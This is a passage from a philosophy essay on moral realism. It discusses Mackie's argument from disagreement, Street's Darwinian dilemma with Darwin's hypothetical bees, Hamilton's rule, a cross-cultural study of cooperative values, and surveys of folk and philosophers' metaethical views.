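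Putnam points out that nobody can define supply and demand in the language of physics, yet there are economic laws about them. So a truth can be missing from physics without being an invention. But while Martians could check what economists say about our markets without wanting the goods themselves, it is harder to see how they could check that chastity is a virtue.

David Wiggins gave a better reply. People agree that 7 + 5 = 12 because, once they understand the sum, there is nothing else to think. If everyone came to agree that slavery is wrong because there was nothing else to think, they would have discovered something, even though its wrongness did not act on their senses. But a realist would need an argument that leaves a defender of slavery with nothing else to think, as arithmetic does for someone who gets a sum wrong. The example of Aristotle suggests that facts about slaves' abilities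 are not enough.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

Mackie began with the fact that moral codes differ between societies, between periods and between classes within one society. Scientists disagree too, but he thought they do so because they draw speculative conclusions from too little evidence, and that moral disagreement has a different source. In his example, people approve of monogamy mostly because they live in a monogamous society, rather than adopting it after working out that it is right. He concluded that differences between moral codes are easier to explain as products of different ways of life than as mostly poor perceptions of objective values.

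The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* presents the argument from disagreement as an inference to the best explanation, so it fails if realists can explain the disagreement as well or better. Realists have several explanations. People who disagree about abortion often also disagree about whether God exists and what God has commanded. Someone facing execution or wanting revenge for a murder may be too biased to judge capital punishment well. And if moral facts are very complicated natural facts, moral disputes could last as long as difficult scientific ones.

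Societies that share a moral principle can also follow different rules because their circumstances differ. A desert village may forbid washing in its only well, while a village beside a large river lets people wash where they like, although both think it wrong to endanger the water supply. Different beliefs about the facts can have the same effect. People who burned witches thought they were punishing murderers, and C. S. Lewis observed that the executions stopped because people stopped believing in witches.

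Mackie considered the reply that moral judgments differ because people apply the same general principles to different circumstances. He answered that people do not usually reach their moral judgments this way. Some things immediately strike them as wrong but strike other people differently. Disagreement about capital punishment supports him. Two people may agree that it deters nobody and still disagree about whether it is right, because one of them thinks some murderers deserve to die. A realist can say that one of them is biased, but needs a way to tell which.

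Nobody has observed people who have all the facts and no biases, so the argument cannot show that moral disagreement would survive ideal conditions. The argument still counts more against Shafer-Landau's view than against Boyd's, because Boyd expects some hard moral questions to have no determinate answer.

### Darwin's bees

All human societies descend from the same ancestors, so they are not fully independent inquirers. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Darwin thought they would have a conscience, but a different one from ours. Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would look for "a milder solution of the population question". Darwin quoted this in his second edition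 and doubted it, noting that many human societies had practised infanticide.

A realist could say that the bees and humans follow one law in different circumstances. Honeybee workers drive out the males before winter, when food is scarce, and a law such as "protect your community from starvation" might require this of bees and something gentler of humans. But if the brothers had a pro tanto claim not to be killed, their sisters ought to feel some compunction about killing them, even if it was necessary, and Darwin's bees would feel none.

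*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) argues against realism from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. People in most societies think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. On Street's account, selection worked indirectly, by shaping tendencies we share with other animals, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it. Our considered judgments grew out of these tendencies. If we had evolved like lions, men might feel called upon to kill children who were not theirs. If we had evolved like social insects, we might value our own survival only for its use to the community. Street admits that such evolutionary claims are partly speculative and presents her conclusions as conditional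 on them.

Realists then have to say how natural selection is related to the moral truths they believe in. They might say that the two are unrelated. Street compares this to letting the wind and tides carry your boat when you want to reach Bermuda. You might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our moral beliefs are probably false. People can reflect carefully on their values, but they can only judge one value by their others, and selection has influenced those as well.

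Alternatively, realists might say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize moral truths, just as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that, as a scientific hypothesis, it is worse than a rival. On the rival account, people who thought they should help those who had helped them did so, which led to more cooperation and more descendants, whether or not their judgment was true. The judgment, on this account, worked rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

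Street gives three reasons to prefer this account. It requires no independent moral truths. It makes clear how moral judgments helped our ancestors, whereas it is unclear how detecting non-natural truths, which cannot physically affect anyone, would have helped them. It also explains tendencies that most realists think mistaken, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. The tracking account cannot explain this tendency by claiming that outsiders really matter less.

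Boyd's claim that evolution made people good at recognizing human needs seems to help naturalists here. Street grants that selection could have made people good at noticing natural facts, but asks how we know that those facts are the moral ones. Sturgeon and Brink would answer by relying on our best moral judgments, such as that Hitler was depraved, but selection has influenced those judgments too. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking account all fail. Even if Artiga is right, creatures that evolved to notice a hive's needs might notice different facts than we do.

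Street concludes that moral truth depends on what creatures value. In the version she uses as an illustration, a moral judgment is true for a person if it would survive their careful reflection on all their values. This would explain why people evolved to hold many true moral beliefs, since the values that selection gave them help determine what is true. But it means giving up a moral law that binds every agent. Darwin's bees might still think, after careful reflection, that they should kill their brothers, and on this view they would be right.

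### Can realists explain their luck?

The best realist reply accepts that moral truths had no influence on evolution. Enoch suggests that both selection and moral truth are connected with survival, which would make our moral beliefs roughly reliable without anything tracking the truth:

1. Survival is usually good.
2. Selection favoured people who valued what helped them and their families to survive.
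3. So selection favoured people whose values were often correct.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that whether a single normative claim is true or false, realists can accept one of the two options in Street's dilemma, so the dilemma adds nothing to their existing doubts about moral knowledge.

Street would object that "survival is usually good" is one of the beliefs whose reliability is in doubt. Realists can reply that scientists use their eyes to study how eyes work. If people had to show that a whole class of beliefs was reliable without using any of them, they couldn't trust their eyes or their memories. I think this is a good defence for someone who already has moral beliefs and wants to know whether evolution gives her a reason to abandon them.

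But Darwin's bees could defend their moral beliefs in the same way. A bee philosopher could begin with "The success of the hive is good", add that selection favoured females who valued what helped the hive, and conclude that the bees' belief in a duty to kill their brothers is probably correct. Enoch and the bee could each be consistent and confident, but neither could use the argument to discover who was mistaken. It therefore gives no reason to expect independent inquirers to agree.

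Independent inquirers might agree that pain is bad, since any creature that can feel pain presumably dislikes it. Street calls pain one of the strongest temptations towards realism and answers with another dilemma. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to see why pain must be bad for them. If it doesn't count, because pain is by definition something the sufferer dislikes, then the badness of pain depends partly on the sufferer's attitude.

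A realist can accept the second description, because what is bad for a creature may depend on what it feels without depending on what anyone *believes* to be bad. This seems to me a good answer, but it helps the realist only a little, because Street is discussing only the reason that pain gives to the creature feeling it. A bee might agree that its own pain is bad and still see nothing wrong with causing its brother pain.

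### Does evolution threaten physics as well?

Natural selection also shaped the brains that physicists use. Street thinks this is less worrying for physics than for morality. Believing that a predator was coming helped our ancestors, and the best explanation is that predators did eat people. Understanding stars didn't help our ancestors have more children, but astrophysics extends abilities they evolved for learning about their surroundings.

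Evolved intuitions about motion are often wrong. Many people expect a moving body to stop as soon as nothing is pushing it. Physicists were able to overcome this expectation because experimental results contradicted it. Moral reflection has fewer ways to correct a badly wrong starting point.

Street's argument may also apply to standards of evidence. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard seminar, describes a common reply similar to Cuneo's reply to Mackie: if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which is much harder to give up. Street thinks her argument probably applies to both. She could still say that electrons do not depend on anyone's attitudes, but inquirers with other standards of evidence might never discover them.

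Evolution gives some reason to expect those standards to be similar everywhere. Creatures that expected the future to be quite unlike the past would fall off cliffs on any planet, however they bred. This argument assumes that the future resembles the past, so it would not convince a complete sceptic. But the values that help a species survive vary much more with its way of life, as the biology of kin shows. According to a rule due to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative if

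*rb* > *c*

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Suppose that helping a brother costs one offspring and gives him three. Human brothers and sisters with the same parents have an *r* of ½, so ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, and selection favours helping. Male bees hatch from unfertilized eggs, which makes a worker's *r* to her brother only ¼. Then ¼ × 3 = 0.75, and selection opposes helping. The same mathematical rule can therefore produce opposite feelings about brothers.

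### Shared morals in 60 societies

If selection and the problems of living together shape morality, human societies should share much of it. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory uses game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicts that no society will regard any of them as bad in itself.

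The study covered 60 societies, from the Maasai to Highland Scots, chosen to represent all the world's main regions. For each one, an archive held at least 1,200 pages of description, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and judged whether each described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They found 962 such judgments, in 761 paragraphs, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance, though other passages showed they also valued respect for property.

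| Behaviour | Favourable judgments | Societies in which researchers found it praised (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 (90%) |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 17 | 9 (15%) |

Despite the almost perfect score, researchers did not find every value in every society. For fair division, they found no evidence either way in 51 of the 60. Curry and colleagues reasonably reply that ethnographers may not have recorded it, and they found more of the values in societies with more written about them. The coding was also generous, since a mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval. Two of the authors did the first round of coding. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis,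 agreed with them only moderately overall and poorly on fair division, and the three then settled their differences by discussion. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes among the general weaknesses of such archives.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies, including the original 60. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with keeping or breaking each of the seven rules and used a computer to count those words in the ethnographies. They again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences between regions and ways of making a living, and the computer's results agreed with the earlier hand coding. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on the choice of 60 societies. But the two studies share an author, a theory and an archive, and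 word counts partly reflect the ethnographers' vocabulary.

Critics whose comments appeared with the 2019 paper thought its theory too narrow. Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also moralize sex and the treatment of the dead, and that people outraged by a man who has sex with a pig are not objecting to him as a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban noted that most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, although saving five is the better cooperative result. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* faults the theory for neglecting disgust and purity. Societies seem to differ a great deal on these values. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, a questionnaire study of 3,902 people in 19 nations found that purity varied with culture more than any other moral concern.

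Societies can also share values and rank them differently. David Wong, another commentator, cites Confucius, who said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow what is right rather than their fathers when the two conflict. Both men valued family and property. The study did not measure how societies settle such conflicts, though its authors had the impression that some put family before the group and others did the reverse.

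Every society can hold a value without that value being a law that applies to every agent. A Maasai who follows "help your own group" helps other Maasai, and the researchers counted going to war for one's group as an example. They also noticed that societies that respected property disagreed about what people could own, and some allowed people to own each other. A slave-owner and an abolitionist could therefore both count as respecting property.

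Curry and colleagues explain the agreement by the advantages of cooperation, without assuming that anyone has discovered a moral truth. Williams would have expected such an explanation. A naturalist can reply that moral truths are partly truths about how to cooperate. Game theory does not apply only to human beings, so Martians who had to live and trade with equals would probably also come to value keeping their word. This gives some support to a moral law that binds creatures who need one another, but not to one that also binds Martians strong enough to take our water without our consent.

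### Do people think morality is objective?

Some realists appeal to a different kind of agreement. They say morality seems objective to ordinary people, and this is a reason to believe it is. According to *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions*, both sides of the debate have generally accepted this and placed the burden of proof on the critics. Psychologists have since tested whether morality seems objective to most people.

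*Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) reviews several dozen such studies. In one of the most influential, published in 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants, mostly American students, that someone else disagreed with them about a moral statement, such as that it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday. Participants could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither was mistaken, that they themselves might be mistaken, or something else. Goodwin and Darley counted only "surely mistaken" as a sign of objectivism, and concluded that people treat their core ethical beliefs as largely objective.

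The answers varied too much by topic to support such a simple conclusion. Most participants treated the statement about robbery as objective, but most did not treat a statement about embryonic stem cell research that way. Jennifer Wright and others repeated the study and let participants decide which statements were moral. Among those statements, the share of objectivist answers ranged from 5% to 85%.

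It is also doubtful that the question measured objectivism. A relativist who thinks her culture determines what is right could answer that a fellow citizen was surely mistaken. Someone who believes in moral truth but is unsure she has grasped it might well answer that she could be wrong, an answer Goodwin and Darley counted against objectivism.

Hagop Sarkissian and his colleagues (2011) tested whether people's judgments about moral disagreement depend on who disagrees. Students in the United States and Singapore considered two people who disagreed about an act, such as killing a child for being ugly, and rated how far they accepted that at least one of the two must be wrong. Most accepted this when both people came from the students' own culture. They accepted it less when one belonged to a very different human society, and tended to reject it when one was an extraterrestrial who cared above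 all about making pentagons. Later researchers found the same pattern in children.

This result is awkward for realists who appeal to common sense, because a law that holds for every agent should hold for extraterrestrials. But the students need not have been relativists. They may have doubted that a being so obsessed with pentagons was a moral agent at all, or thought that it could not be blamed, just as few people blame a lion for killing cubs.

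Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, designed a survey to avoid the earlier problems. They explained the issues to participants, checked that they understood, and offered them more alternatives to realism. Participants chose a non-objectivist answer 87% of the time on abstract questions and 92% of the time on concrete cases. Many thought that moral truth depends on both their own beliefs and those of their culture. One reason for caution is that the non-objectivist answers included the theory that morality depends on God's commands, and many believers would consider such a morality objective.

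Even if everyone believed in objective morality, this would be weak evidence for it, because people's belief in it can change for reasons unrelated to whether a moral law exists. People can become more objectivist when experimenters tell them that others share their view, and those who want more strongly to punish a wrongdoer also become more objectivist about what he did. For the same reason, the finding that most people are not objectivists does little to refute realism. It mainly removes an advantage realists had claimed at the start.

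### What philosophers think

Philosophers have at least considered the arguments. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, answered by 1,785 philosophers, found that about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% towards anti-realism. On laws of nature, about 54% favoured non-Humean views, which include the governing account, and about 31% favoured Humean views, such as the best-system account. So philosophers agreed slightly more about moral realism than about what a law of physics is.

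These figures do not show that moral laws are better established than physical ones. The physics question concerned what makes something a law, and philosophers who give opposite answers still accept the same equations. Moral realists do not agree on the moral laws in this way. Some are utilitarians, some follow Ross, and Dancy thinks there are no moral laws.

Most of the philosophers surveyed did not endorse a moral law that gives every agent a reason to obey it. When asked about more specific theories, about 32% favoured naturalist realism and 27% non-naturalism, and naturalists such as Boyd and Railton accept that a Martian might have no reason to care about morality. The philosophers were also far from independent, since most had read the same books and many had taught one another.
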